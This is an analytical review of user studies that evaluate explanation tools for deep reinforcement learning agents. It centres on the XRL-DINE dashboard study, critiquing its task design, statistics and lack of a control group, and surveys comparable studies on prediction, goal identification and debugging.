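Time runs from left to right on the dashboard. Lines at the top show the state, and the rewards in each channel appear below them, with markers at the peaks and low points. Further down, the dashboard shows the agent's actions and the uncertain actions, each in the colour of the goal that favoured an alternative. Selecting a time step opens its dominance chart.

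The state lines take some practice to read. XRL-DINE standardises them by plotting how far each quantity is from its own average, so that server counts and times in milliseconds fit on one scale. A line shows an engineer that the number of servers is falling, but not that it is falling from ten to eight. In the published example, the line for traffic plots the time between requests, so it goes down when traffic goes up.

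The example starts at time step 22,575, after the agent's training has stabilized. Counting from there, traffic peaks briefly at step 2, rises again between steps 4 and 6, and then stays near that higher level. The agent goes from ten servers to eight by step 5 and lowers the dimmer from 0.1 to 0 by step 7. It then changes nothing until step 13. Pages load quickly and server rent falls, but the application earns less because it no longer delivers any optional content.

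The revenue sub-agent would have added servers from step 2 to step 13, and the agent could then have turned the optional content back on without slowing the pages. Feit and colleagues see three reasonable responses to the extra traffic: pay for more servers, give up optional content, or do nothing and let users wait. The agent gave up the optional content. If the engineers would rather pay for servers, they can change the reward function.

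Feit and colleagues suggest that the agent might also favour the dimmer because it works immediately, while a new server takes time to start. The dominance chart can't separate this from a preference for cheap servers, because both affect the same action values.

### The questionnaire

Participants did the whole study in an online questionnaire, which took 30 to 45 minutes and could not be paused. Metzger and colleagues had first tested it on five researchers, who thought aloud while they worked, and then reworded ambiguous tasks.

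The questionnaire began by asking participants to imagine that they were software engineers who wanted to understand an agent's decisions. They rated their own experience with machine learning, reinforcement learning, adaptive systems, cloud computing and XRL-DINE. Then they read a description of SWIM, the agent's goals, its actions with their typical effects, and the parts of the dashboard. This text remained available throughout. Next, they answered comprehension questions about the agent's goals, its actions, and which part of the dashboard shows which information. Participants who got these wrong could still continue.

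Participants then completed the eight tasks using an interactive dashboard for 21 time steps of the SWIM scenario. For each task, they chose one answer from a list in random order. The survey software timed each task from when the question appeared until the participant submitted an answer, so the times included reading. After each task, participants ticked the parts of the dashboard they had used.

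Metzger and colleagues calculated effectiveness and efficiency from these answers. Someone who gets six of the eight tasks right in ten minutes has an effectiveness of 75% and an efficiency of 0.6 correct tasks per minute. Efficiency is hard to interpret without effectiveness. A person who guesses on all eight tasks in two minutes and gets two right has an efficiency of 1, which is higher than the 0.8 of a careful person who gets all eight right in ten minutes.

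After the tasks, participants answered questions from the Technology Acceptance Model, a widely used questionnaire about whether people find a technology useful and easy to use. They rated statements such as "Using the XRL-DINE Dashboard would make it easier to do my job" on a five-point scale from extremely unlikely to extremely likely. Few people have a job that involves debugging such agents, so many participants had to imagine one. The questionnaire ended with open questions about problems and possible improvements, and questions about age, education and occupation.

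For their 2024 journal article, Metzger and colleagues added a control group without the dashboard and also asked participants to rate their confidence in their answers.

### The three groups of tasks

The first group of tasks is about why the application is in a particular state, and participants had to distinguish actions from adaptations. An action is any decision by the agent, including the decision to change nothing, while an adaptation is an action that changes the system. In the published example, the agent takes seven actions from step 7 to step 13, but none is an adaptation. To explain why eight servers are running at step 10, a participant would have to look at the steps before step 7 where the agent removed two servers.

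The second group of tasks covers why the agent took a particular action at a given time step, how certain it was, and what it might have done instead. At step 13 of the example, the agent changes nothing, but the markers show that the revenue sub-agent would add a server and the running-costs sub-agent would remove one. These tasks rely on the marker with the confusing name. Participants could reasonably give different answers depending on whether they judge the agent's certainty from the total height of the columns or from the markers.

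In the third group, participants identify the main goal the agent pursues, the goal behind a particular decision, and the goals that the alternatives would have served. At step 13, the alternative of adding a server would have served revenue. The goal behind the decision is harder to name because, as the table illustrates, user satisfaction has the largest segment but running costs determined the choice. An answer key has to list one of these as correct, and an engineer who wanted the agent to behave differently would mainly need to know about running costs.

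### What the researchers simplified

Metzger and colleagues kept both thresholds at their default values, 0.3 for ρ and 0.1 for φ, so that the dashboard was simpler to use and every participant worked with the same markers. In real use, the thresholds are among the tool's main controls, and the researchers expect engineers to set them high for a rough overview and low for detailed debugging. An engineer who sets them badly will see either hundreds of markers or none, and the study couldn't measure how often that would happen.

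The excerpt showed only 21 decisions, so participants could look at all of them, and some of the questions gave the time step. Both choices make the tasks comparable, but they also remove the need to find the right decision among the many that a running system makes, which is the problem interestingness elements are meant to solve.

Participants also chose from given answers. An engineer at work has no such list, and coming up with a possible explanation is often harder than recognising one. But the researchers wanted a questionnaire that was easy to repeat and send to more people, and open answers would have been slower to grade and easier to dispute.

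Perhaps the most unusual simplification was hiding the reward function from participants. Metzger and colleagues explain that the formula would have revealed the weights. Participants could then have named the agent's main goal by picking the channel with a weight of 4, without looking at the dashboard. That is a good reason to hide it in an experiment, but engineers who debug an agent normally have the reward function, and often wrote it. Their job is to compare what the formula rewards with what the agent does. They might notice from the formula that latency beyond one second adds almost no penalty, and then use the dashboard to check whether this affects the agent's behaviour.

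Finally, participants had no fault to find or repair. The researchers built XRL-DINE to help engineers debug reward functions, and they describe the tasks as related to debugging, but the questions cover only what the agent did and why. Even in the existing scenario, the researchers could have told participants that the shop's owner prefers paying for servers to losing revenue, and then asked which weight they would change and in which direction. In the table's example, the same kind of first estimate as for the web shop's cost weight suggests that the revenue weight would have to rise from 2 to about 4.5 for adding a server to draw level, which participants could not work out by looking up a colour.

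### Can participants read the answers off the dashboard?

Judging by how Metzger and colleagues describe the tasks, participants could largely complete them by looking up information on the dashboard. The list of actions shows when the agent last changed something. The coloured markers show which alternatives there were at a given step, and each colour stands for the goal behind the alternative. The dominance chart shows which goal has the largest segment. Once participants knew where to look, there was often little left to work out, and they had already answered comprehension questions about which part of the dashboard contains what. They took an average of 77 seconds per task, including reading the question, which is about right for looking something up.

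The study's design also suggests that a correct answer was one that agreed with the dashboard. The researchers wrote the tasks to cover what people can find out with XRL-DINE, so the questions came from the tool and not from a study of what engineers need to know. They withheld the reward function so that participants had to rely on the dashboard, and they initially decided against a control group because they thought people without XRL-DINE could only guess.

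In the researchers' defence, engineers are supposed to read answers off a dashboard, and a tool that makes hard questions easy to answer this way is working as intended. A participant who reads the dominance chart correctly has also learned something true about the agent, but that is less than a mental model. Someone may know that revenue favoured another server at step 13 and still not know what the agent will do when traffic doubles.

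Some tasks clearly could not be answered at a glance, because participants had to distinguish actions from adaptations and remember the special meaning of "uncertain". These difficulties largely concern the tool's vocabulary, so success or failure on such a task may reflect how carefully a participant read the instructions rather than how well they understood the agent.

Questions about situations not on the screen would separate the two better. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants watched three agents play the video game Amidar, with or without explanations. They then saw 36 still images from the game and predicted how each agent would perform. The XRL-DINE study could have used the SWIM excerpt for a similar forward simulation, showing participants the full dashboard for 14 of the 21 time steps and only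 traffic and response times for the other seven.

Researchers could also test what the eight existing tasks measure by giving a second group the same dashboard with neutral labels, so that "revenue" becomes "goal B" and "add a server" becomes "action 4". They would change the questions and instructions to match. These participants would know nothing about web servers or the agent's purpose. If they scored as well as the first group, the tasks would mainly measure chart reading. If they did much worse, the original participants must have been using some understanding of the application, although part of that could be what any software engineer already knows about servers.

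## What did the software engineers understand, and compared with what?

The participants in the XRL-DINE study answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. In their 2023 preprint, Metzger and colleagues compared this with random guessing, which gets about one in five right. But an engineer without the dashboard would not guess at random, so a more useful comparison is with a group of similar people who answer without it. The 2023 study had no such group, but the researchers added one for their 2024 journal article.

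### Scores on the eight tasks

Between 26 January and 24 February 2023, 54 people completed the questionnaire and another 23 filled in part of it. Metzger and colleagues analysed only the complete ones. They measured performance with two formulas:

effectiveness = Σcᵢ / n

efficiency = Σcᵢ / Σtᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the participant got task i right and 0 if not, n is the number of tasks, and tᵢ is the time in minutes the participant spent on task i.

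| Task | Correct answers (of 54) | Effectiveness | Average time | Effectiveness corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 65% | 2:00 | 55% |
| 2 | 49 | 91% | 0:56 | 88% |
| 3 | 51 | 94% | 0:47 | 93% |
| 4 | 33 | 61% | 1:59 | 51% |
| 5 | 34 | 63% | 1:30 | 53% |
| 6 | 43 | 80% | 1:05 | 74% |
| 7 | 37 | 69% | 0:46 | 60% |
| 8 | 45 | 83% | 1:16 | 79% |
| All | 327 (of 432) | 76% | 1:17 | 69% |

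The last column, which is not in the preprint, estimates the share k of participants who knew the answer. It assumes that the rest picked an answer at random, with a chance g of being right. The share of correct answers is then p = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (p − g) / (1 − g). The chance level averaged 21% over the eight tasks, which corresponds to roughly five possible answers per task. The table uses this average for g throughout, because the preprint doesn't give chance levels for individual tasks. For all tasks together, p is 327/432 = 0.757, so k is about 0.69.

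This correction is rough, because people who are unsure rarely choose at random. If they could rule out all but two of the answers, half of their guesses would be right, and the 327 correct answers would mean that participants knew only about 51% of them. A tempting wrong answer would make unsure people do worse than chance, so the correction would underestimate what they knew.

Still, most participants were clearly not just guessing. Eighteen people, a third of the group, got all eight tasks right, which a random guesser would manage about four times in a million. One person got none right, and the other 35 averaged 5.2 out of 8. Metzger and colleagues compared the participants' scores with random answers using a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The effect size was 0.82, where 0 means no difference and values near 1 mean that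 almost every participant outscored almost every random guesser. That is a very large effect, but random guessing is easy to beat, since someone who gets half the tasks right already scores far above it.

Scores differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Metzger and colleagues report 80% for tasks about the application's state, 72% for those about single decisions and 77% for those about goals. These figures match the table if the state tasks are 1 and 3, the decision tasks are 2, 4 and 5, and the goal tasks are 6 to 8. The researchers conclude that participants were best at working out why the application was in a particular state. But the 80% is the average of two tasks, with scores of 65% and 94%, so a different choice of questions could easily have changed the order.

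Tasks 4 and 5 had the lowest scores and were among the slowest. Both are in the group of tasks about why the agent made a decision and what it might have done instead. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may be less straightforward, at least in the time they take. This difficulty matters because their paper, following earlier research on explanation, says that people mostly want to know why one thing happened instead of another. After the correction for guessing, only about half of the participants seem to have known the answers to these two tasks. The confusing name of the "uncertain" marker may have contributed to the low scores.

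Participants spent the least time on Task 7 on average, yet 17 people got it wrong. They may have chosen an answer that looked obvious and moved on. In debugging, a quick mistake like this could be worse than a slow one, because an engineer who is still puzzled will probably keep looking.

### How long a correct answer took

Metzger and colleagues report an average efficiency of 0.67, which means two thirds of a correct task per minute, or about 1.5 minutes per correct task. They misinterpret it as a little over two thirds of a minute per correct task. The table confirms that this is too short, because participants averaged 77 seconds per task even when wrong answers are counted.

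Participants averaged 6.06 correct answers in 10.3 minutes, or 0.59 per minute, which is lower than the reported efficiency. The difference probably arises because the researchers calculated each person's efficiency first and then took the average, which gives fast people more influence. For example, if one person gets eight tasks right in 5 minutes and another gets four right in 16 minutes, their efficiencies are 1.6 and 0.25 correct answers per minute. The average of the two is 0.93, but together they got 12 correct answers in 21 minutes, or 0.57 per minute.

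The preprint also gives two efficiencies for the tasks about single decisions, 0.76 and 0.57, and none for the tasks about goals. The 0.76 evidently belongs to the tasks about goals, since their average in the task results is 0.76.

Metzger and colleagues call the time per correct task reasonable, but they had no other tool or group of people to compare it with. Efficiency would also be a poor measure for such a comparison, because people can score well on it by guessing quickly.

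### Failed checks and unfinished questionnaires

Only 22 of the 54 participants passed all the comprehension checks, although they could still look at the text with the answers. These 22 averaged 82% effectiveness and 0.77 efficiency. The other 32 must have averaged about 71% effectiveness, judging from the overall totals.

So more than half of the participants misread or overlooked at least one thing in the instructions and still got most of the tasks right. The checks may have been strict, since they were multiple-choice questions and a participant may have failed by missing one box. People may also have been able to do many of the tasks without fully understanding the instructions, for example by matching a colour on the dashboard to an answer. The number of people who failed each check would help to separate these explanations. If most of the 32 failed a question about the dashboard's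 layout, they could have learned the layout later by using it. It would be harder to explain how people who misunderstood the agent's goals answered questions about those goals correctly.

Metzger and colleagues based their main result on all 54 participants and reported the 22 separately. That seems better than dropping the 32, because engineers at work also skim instructions. The 82% is a useful estimate of how well careful readers do, but it doesn't show that better instructions would raise everyone's score to that level, because careful readers may also be better at the tasks for other reasons.

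A different kind of check tests only whether people are paying attention, typically by telling them to tick a particular answer. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a study in which people played a cooking game with an agent, included such checks in several of its questionnaires. Using both kinds would have made the XRL-DINE results easier to interpret, because someone who passes the attention checks but gets the dashboard's layout wrong has probably read the explanation without understanding it.

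Of the 77 people who started the questionnaire, 23 (30%) did not finish it, and the preprint does not report where they stopped. Some may have left because the questionnaire was long and they could not pause it. But if people left because they could not make sense of the dashboard, the results from the remaining 54 are too favourable. Average effectiveness would have been 59% if all 23 had stayed and done no better than chance, and 68% if they had got half the tasks right. Even 59% is far above the 21% expected from random guessing, so the dropouts don't threaten the finding that participants beat chance. They do make it hard to say how well a typical engineer who opens the dashboard would do.

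### Would a control group have been unfair?

In the preprint, Metzger and colleagues explain why they gave every participant the XRL-DINE dashboard. They built it because they believe engineers cannot understand a deep RL agent's decisions without support. They argue that people without the dashboard would have "no realistic chance" of solving the tasks except by guessing, so comparing them with people who had it would be unfair and would measure only that unfairness.

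The argument assumes that people without the dashboard can only guess, which a control group would test. If they can only guess, they will score about 21%, and the researchers will have strong evidence for their view. A small group would be enough. Fifteen people guessing at random on eight tasks would average within about 7 percentage points of the chance level 95% of the time, so an average of 50% would clearly show that they weren't guessing at random.

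Giving the tool to only some participants is also not unfair to the others, as nobody is competing for a prize. The difference between the groups is the tool's benefit, which the study was meant to find, so a huge difference would count in XRL-DINE's favor.

Participants would have known quite a lot without the dashboard. Most of them worked or studied in software engineering, and the questionnaire gave everyone the agent's goals and a list of its actions with examples of their typical effects. Someone who has read this and is asked which goal removing a server would serve can answer "running costs" without seeing a chart. Metzger and colleagues make this point when they present their example, writing that removing servers "intuitively leads to lower server costs" and that someone with some knowledge of the domain might expect the revenue sub-agent's suggestions.

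Domain knowledge can also mislead. Because more servers mean faster pages, an engineer without the dashboard might well say that adding one serves user satisfaction. In the published example, though, the revenue sub-agent repeatedly favored adding servers, to make room for optional content. On a question like this, a control group could do worse than chance, and comparing the dashboard with guessing would then understate its benefit. The 21% baseline could therefore be too high or too low.

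The usefulness of a control group also depends on what it gets instead of the dashboard. If it got only the written description, it would have no record of what happened at any time step. The comparison would then measure the benefit of everything on the screen, including the plain list of the agent's actions, which any engineer could get from a log file. That list shows when the agent last changed something, which may be enough to answer some of the questions about the application's state.

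A more demanding comparison would give the control group the states, actions and rewards, and leave out only the markers and dominance charts that XRL-DINE adds. This would test Metzger and colleagues' claim that nobody can work out from such a record how a realistic agent makes decisions. If people with the plain record did as well as the actual participants on the tasks about states and goals, but guessed on the tasks about single decisions, they would average 57%, and the benefit of the explanations would shrink from 55 percentage points to 19. This scenario probably understates the benefit of XRL-DINE, because the record alone would leave people unsure about at least some of the goals, but the 2023 results can't rule it out.

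Metzger and colleagues are right about some of the questions. A control group that had never seen any output from the revenue sub-agent couldn't know which action it preferred at step 13. The solution is to choose questions that both groups can attempt and that an engineer would care about, such as what the agent will do next or which reward weight to change.

Other researchers have run control groups with deep RL agents in this way. In the Amidar study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, people without explanations had a simpler screen and needed less than five minutes of training, so the groups may have differed in how long they spent on the material as well as in what they saw. In the cooking-game study, everyone could play with the agent, and participants got explanations as text, as audio or not at all. The researchers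 assigned people at random in blocks of six, two to each condition, which kept the groups close to equal in size.

Metzger and colleagues correctly take the comparison with random answers as confirmation that participants did not just guess. They also conclude that XRL-DINE "indeed helps" engineers understand the agent's decisions, but to show this they would have needed to know how engineers do without it. In the preprint, they suggest follow-up work comparing XRL-DINE with the two techniques it combines. That comparison would be valuable because it could show whether the markers add anything to reward decomposition, but it wouldn't show whether engineers need an explanation tool at all.

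### The 2024 study with a control group

For the journal version, published in September 2024, Metzger and colleagues split 73 software engineers into a treatment group with access to XRL-DINE and a control group without it, a design they had previously argued against. They analysed how well participants answered questions about the agent's decisions, how confident they were in their answers, how useful and easy to use they found XRL-DINE, and how they used the dashboard.

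The article's abstract describes this design but reports no results. It omits the group sizes, the scores, any statistical test of the difference between the groups, and the findings on confidence, ratings and dashboard use. The figures of 76% and 21% come from the preprint and should not be read as the scores of the treatment and control groups.

The researchers also don't explain in the abstract how they formed the groups. The preprint had 54 participants, 19 fewer than the total of 73. If the researchers kept the original 54 as the treatment group and recruited 19 people later as controls, differences in experience or motivation could explain part of any difference in scores. This would be much less of a concern if they assigned all 73 at random. The number of people who dropped out of each group also matters. Control participants who found the questions impossible may have been more likely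 to leave, and those who stayed may have been the most capable, which would make the dashboard look less helpful than it is.

If the control group scored close to 21%, the researchers' original prediction would be right, though a critic could still object that the questions covered information that only the dashboard shows. A control score of around 50% would mean that engineers can work out a good deal from general knowledge, and that the preprint's comparison overstated the benefit by about 30 percentage points. Scores for individual tasks would be more informative than either average. A tool that mainly helps with questions about why the agent preferred one action to another is doing what its developers intended, even if it adds little on questions that engineers could answer from a log.

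Asking about confidence adds information that scores don't provide, because charts may make people feel that they understand an agent whether or not they do. If two engineers both blame the running-costs weight for a problem that the revenue weight caused, the unsure one will probably test the idea before changing anything, while the certain one may change the wrong weight and retrain the agent. A good explanation should raise confidence more for correct answers than for wrong ones. If it raised both equally, the treatment group would be more confident than the control group when wrong.

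Data on how participants used the dashboard could help show whether they relied on the explanations. Metzger and colleagues collected such data in 2023 but did not report it in the preprint. If people solved a task using only the list of actions, we could learn little about XRL-DINE's explanations from their success. If those who opened the dominance chart did much better than those who didn't, the chart probably helped, although people who understand the dashboard may be more likely to open the chart.

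### What participants thought of the dashboard

Participants in the 2023 study generally liked XRL-DINE. On the statements about usefulness, 64% of the ratings were "quite likely" or "extremely likely" and 15% were negative. Ratings for ease of use were lower, with 53% positive and 28% negative. Participants responded best to the statement that the dashboard would make their jobs easier, which 72% rated positively and 10% negatively.

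Metzger and colleagues also write that every statement received at least 57% positive ratings. This can't be true if the average for ease of use was 53%.

The researchers took some care not to inflate the ratings. They listed the negative answers first, because people tend to choose the first option that roughly fits their opinion. They also collected the ratings after the tasks, so participants were judging something they had used. But Jan Laufer, one of the researchers, had contacted every participant by e-mail or in person, and some may have rated the dashboard more favorably because they knew who was asking.

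As with the scores, it isn't clear what participants were comparing the dashboard with when they rated it. An engineer who has never tried to debug a deep RL agent may agree that XRL-DINE would make the job easier simply because some information is better than none. The same engineer might prefer a plain log with a search box. The researchers could have let participants try both and asked which they would rather use.

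More than a quarter of participants had trouble understanding the visualisation or getting the dashboard to do what they wanted, and 31% of the ratings for ease of learning were negative. Several participants also criticised the visualisation in written comments. The study used 21 time steps and fixed thresholds, so a real system with thousands of decisions and adjustable thresholds would probably cause more of these problems.

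Metzger and colleagues proposed conversational explanations as one possible improvement, and their chatbot, Chat4XAI, followed in September 2023. In *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems*, they point out that older dialogue systems required developers to define the possible questions and answers in advance, but a chatbot built on ChatGPT does not. Such a chatbot could help an engineer who doesn't know which chart to look at. The researchers could test this by giving the same eight tasks to two groups of engineers, one with the dashboard and one with the chatbot.

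## How else can understanding of an agent be tested with a simple task, and what have such tests found?

Participants in the XRL-DINE study could find most of the answers on the dashboard. Other researchers have set tasks whose answers are not on the screen, such as predicting what an agent will do next or working out which reward its developers used to train it.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for such tasks. They observe that studies of explainable reinforcement learning mostly ask participants for opinions, such as whether an explanation was clear. The answers can change with the wording of the question, and they don't show whether anyone can use the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do.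 For debugging, they suggest asking participants to predict the agent's next action, its overall goal, its goal for the next few steps, or what would have to change for it to act differently. They also suggest timing the answers, though they call this very noisy.

These tasks limit which explanations researchers can test, because some explanations state the answer outright. Asking participants for the agent's goal over the next few steps mostly avoids this problem, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine that goal, so researchers might have to label it by hand.

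Many researchers avoid the problem by showing people explanations first and then testing them on new situations without explanations. This is harder for participants, who have to generalize from a few examples.

### Predicting the next action

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. The explanations follow a chain of causes from an action to the reward. For example, if a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the answer is that it needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

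The 120 participants, recruited online, watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action and got causal explanations. A second group got a more detailed version, and a third got explanations from an older method, which names the quantities that an action is likely to increase. A control group saw only the clips. Everyone then watched eight new clips and, for each, chose the agent's next action from a short list. The right answer was the action the agent took in the recording of the game.

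Participants got two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so the maximum was 16. The average score was 10.9 with causal explanations, 10.2 with the detailed version, 9.0 with the older method and 8.5 in the control group. Participants given causal explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.006, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the explanations made no difference) and those given the older method (p = 0.034). Those given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either group.

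These points are hard to interpret, because someone who answers "I don't know" eight times gets 8. Madumal and colleagues also calculated the scores with no points for that answer, and the averages barely changed, so few participants had used it. By this count, participants with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right (68%) and the control group 4.2 (53%). The explanations therefore added a little more than one correct prediction. The control group showed that participants could get more than half right just by watching the agent play.

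Madumal and colleagues also had a program predict the agent's actions from the causal model behind the explanations, and it was right 94.7% of the time. The comparison with participants is rough because the program faced different situations, but the causal model seems to have contained far more information about the agent than people took from it. Neither asking more questions nor having experience with StarCraft was associated with higher scores. The explanations also had no significant effect on trust, and the researchers suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy player.

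This method requires someone to draw the graph of causes by hand. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) infer it from recorded games instead. They tested their explanations with experts on a smaller strategy game, in what they call an exploratory qualitative study. The experts found the tool useful for inspecting strategies, but such a study can't measure how much the explanations improved their understanding of the agent.

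Gyevnar and Towers warn that next actions may be easy to guess, and Gajcin and Dusparic's study in *RACCER* (2023) illustrates this. The study compared counterfactuals from RACCER, which searches for situations the agent could actually reach, with those from GANterfactual-RL. The agent must move around a 5-by-5 grid and shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block its way, and it can go around them or chop them down.

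The researchers analysed answers from 121 people, of whom 63 saw counterfactual explanations from RACCER and 58 saw ones from GANterfactual-RL. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten others without any. The RACCER group was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the GANterfactual-RL group (p = 0.0185).

Gajcin and Dusparic had trained one agent to keep costs low, so it walks around walls, and the other to finish quickly, so it chops through them. Participants then answered a harder question about which agent they would choose to save costs and which to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, when guessing would give 50%. Participants could predict three quarters of the agents' moves but could hardly tell which agent was trained to finish quickly.

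The likely reason is that both agents usually do the same thing. Either one will shoot a dragon in plain view, which anyone who knows the rules can predict. They clearly differ only in situations with walls. The study had no group without explanations, so nobody knows how much of the 76% came from knowing the rules alone, though a good deal of it probably did. In a separate computational test, the agent took the action given in the explanation in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactual situations, compared with all of RACCER's. Gajcin and Dusparic removed unrealistic situations before the user study, which may have removed some of the false explanations too. If many remained, they lowered people's scores by only five percentage points.

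### Describing how the agent decides

Participants can also explain the agent in their own words. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tried this with 124 people at a US university, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four quadrants of the map each turn. In a two-hour session, participants predicted what the agent would attack at each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did.

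After each prediction, one group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The reward bars come from reward decomposition, which XRL-DINE also uses. They had six channels, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked the descriptions against four basic ideas, worth 25% each, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for mistakes. Two researchers independently marked a fifth of the descriptions and agreed more than 80% of the time. One of them then marked the rest.

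Only the group with both explanations significantly beat the control group (p = 0.005). Judging from the test statistic, the gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large compared with the differences between individuals. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better on average than those who didn't (p = 0.012, about 0.46 standard deviations). The gap for saliency maps was smaller and less certain (p = 0.086, about 0.31 standard deviations). With around 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either explanation alone.

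Participants could earn some marks by repeating the instructions. One of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers introduced the reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

Other answers are stronger evidence of understanding. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This was a real flaw. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its allies, and its action values still included those accidents although it no longer acted at random. A multiple-choice question about the flaw would have revealed it. However, only eight of the about 60 people who saw the bars noticed it.

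When the same participants predicted the agent's decisions, by contrast, no group was consistently better, and nobody improved over the 14 decisions. In some situations, such as when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did no better than chance. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant got such a decision right with the simple rule that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

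The fullest explanation helped people describe the agent but sometimes made them worse at predicting it. Engineers who can name the goals behind a decision from XRL-DINE's chart of reward channels may still be unable to predict what the agent will do next.

### Identifying the agent's goal

An agent's goal is easier to establish than its reasoning because the goal comes from the reward the developers chose. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and then ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

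The researchers showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of four goals the agent was pursuing. The explanation stayed on the screen. Each person answered four questions for each of four methods, for a total of 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
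| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| TRD Summarisation | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the video beat chance for every goal, with scores from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The reward forecast was modestly successful overall, mostly because of one goal. Participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to die, and averaged about 30% on the other three. Only that agent's forecast rewards were negative, so participants could identify it by the minus sign.

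Participants who saw only the next action identified one goal, survival, 46.5% of the time, well above chance. But they chose survival more often than any other answer, whichever agent they saw, so part of that score comes from their general tendency to choose it.

Saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. For example, they most often identified the agent whose goal was to die as one whose goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think that the parts of the picture people consider important for a goal differ from those the network uses. This would be the same kind of misreading that Atrey and colleagues found with tunnels in Breakout.

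The study had no group without explanations, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as a baseline. The video beat that description by 24 percentage points. It is less clear that the video succeeded as an explanation, because it shows the agent playing, and a participant who sees the agent chase ghosts needs to understand little else. Researchers could test whether the choice of a similar moment matters by showing other people random clips of the same agent.

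*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses such a comparison for language models. Its 20 participants saw four of a model's responses and picked the objective behind them from four descriptions. An algorithm chose the responses in half of the 400 trials, and they were picked at random in the other half.

Towers and colleagues mention other weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and there were only four questions per method. The agents also sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals, which would mislead even a careful observer. Still, this task has a big advantage over predicting single moves, because participants can't work out the answer from the rules of the game, which are the same for all four agents.

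### Finding what went wrong

Engineers usually want an explanation because something has failed. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested whether counterfactuals help people diagnose crashes in a highway driving simulation. The method takes the actions that led to a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. For instance, it might find that slowing down two steps earlier would have prevented the crash.

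Sixty people in two groups studied ten simulated car crashes. Both groups saw which action to change, but only one also saw what the car should have done instead. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action was at fault and how to correct it. The researchers chose crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented, so they could determine the right answer from the simulator. They dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

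Seeing the full counterfactuals made no clear difference. People who had seen them found the faulty action in 42.6% of cases and corrected it in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the others. If the groups were equal in size, 115 of 270 answers correctly identified the faulty action in one group and 114 of 270 in the other. The study was too small to rule out a benefit of several percentage points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

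The result shows that the extra information about what the car should have done didn't help people with new crashes. It doesn't show that explanations in general are useless for diagnosis, because both groups got one. A driver who learns that braking would have prevented one crash doesn't necessarily know whether to brake or change lanes in the next. An engineer using ACTER would also have an explanation of the crash under investigation, but giving participants that explanation in a test would give away the answer. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex for non-experts and hope to repeat it with people who know reinforcement learning.

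Counterfactuals have done much better when the fault was in what the agent could see. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with the video game Space Invaders. The researchers masked the pixels that showed the agent's own ship, so the agent could not see its position. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactuals. This flaw affected everything the agent did, so each new example gave participants more evidence of it, whereas each crash in the ACTER study had to be worked out separately.

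Rachum and colleagues, who include Gyevnar, propose repair as another test of understanding, reasoning that people understand a mechanism if they can fix it when it breaks. They consider this view partial, like those behind other tests, but measurable. They point out that none of the debugging measures Gyevnar and Towers proposed requires a repair, and they have designed a test that does. A developer gets a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, and the score is how well the agent performs after the repair. In one example, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent settle for small treasures nearby.

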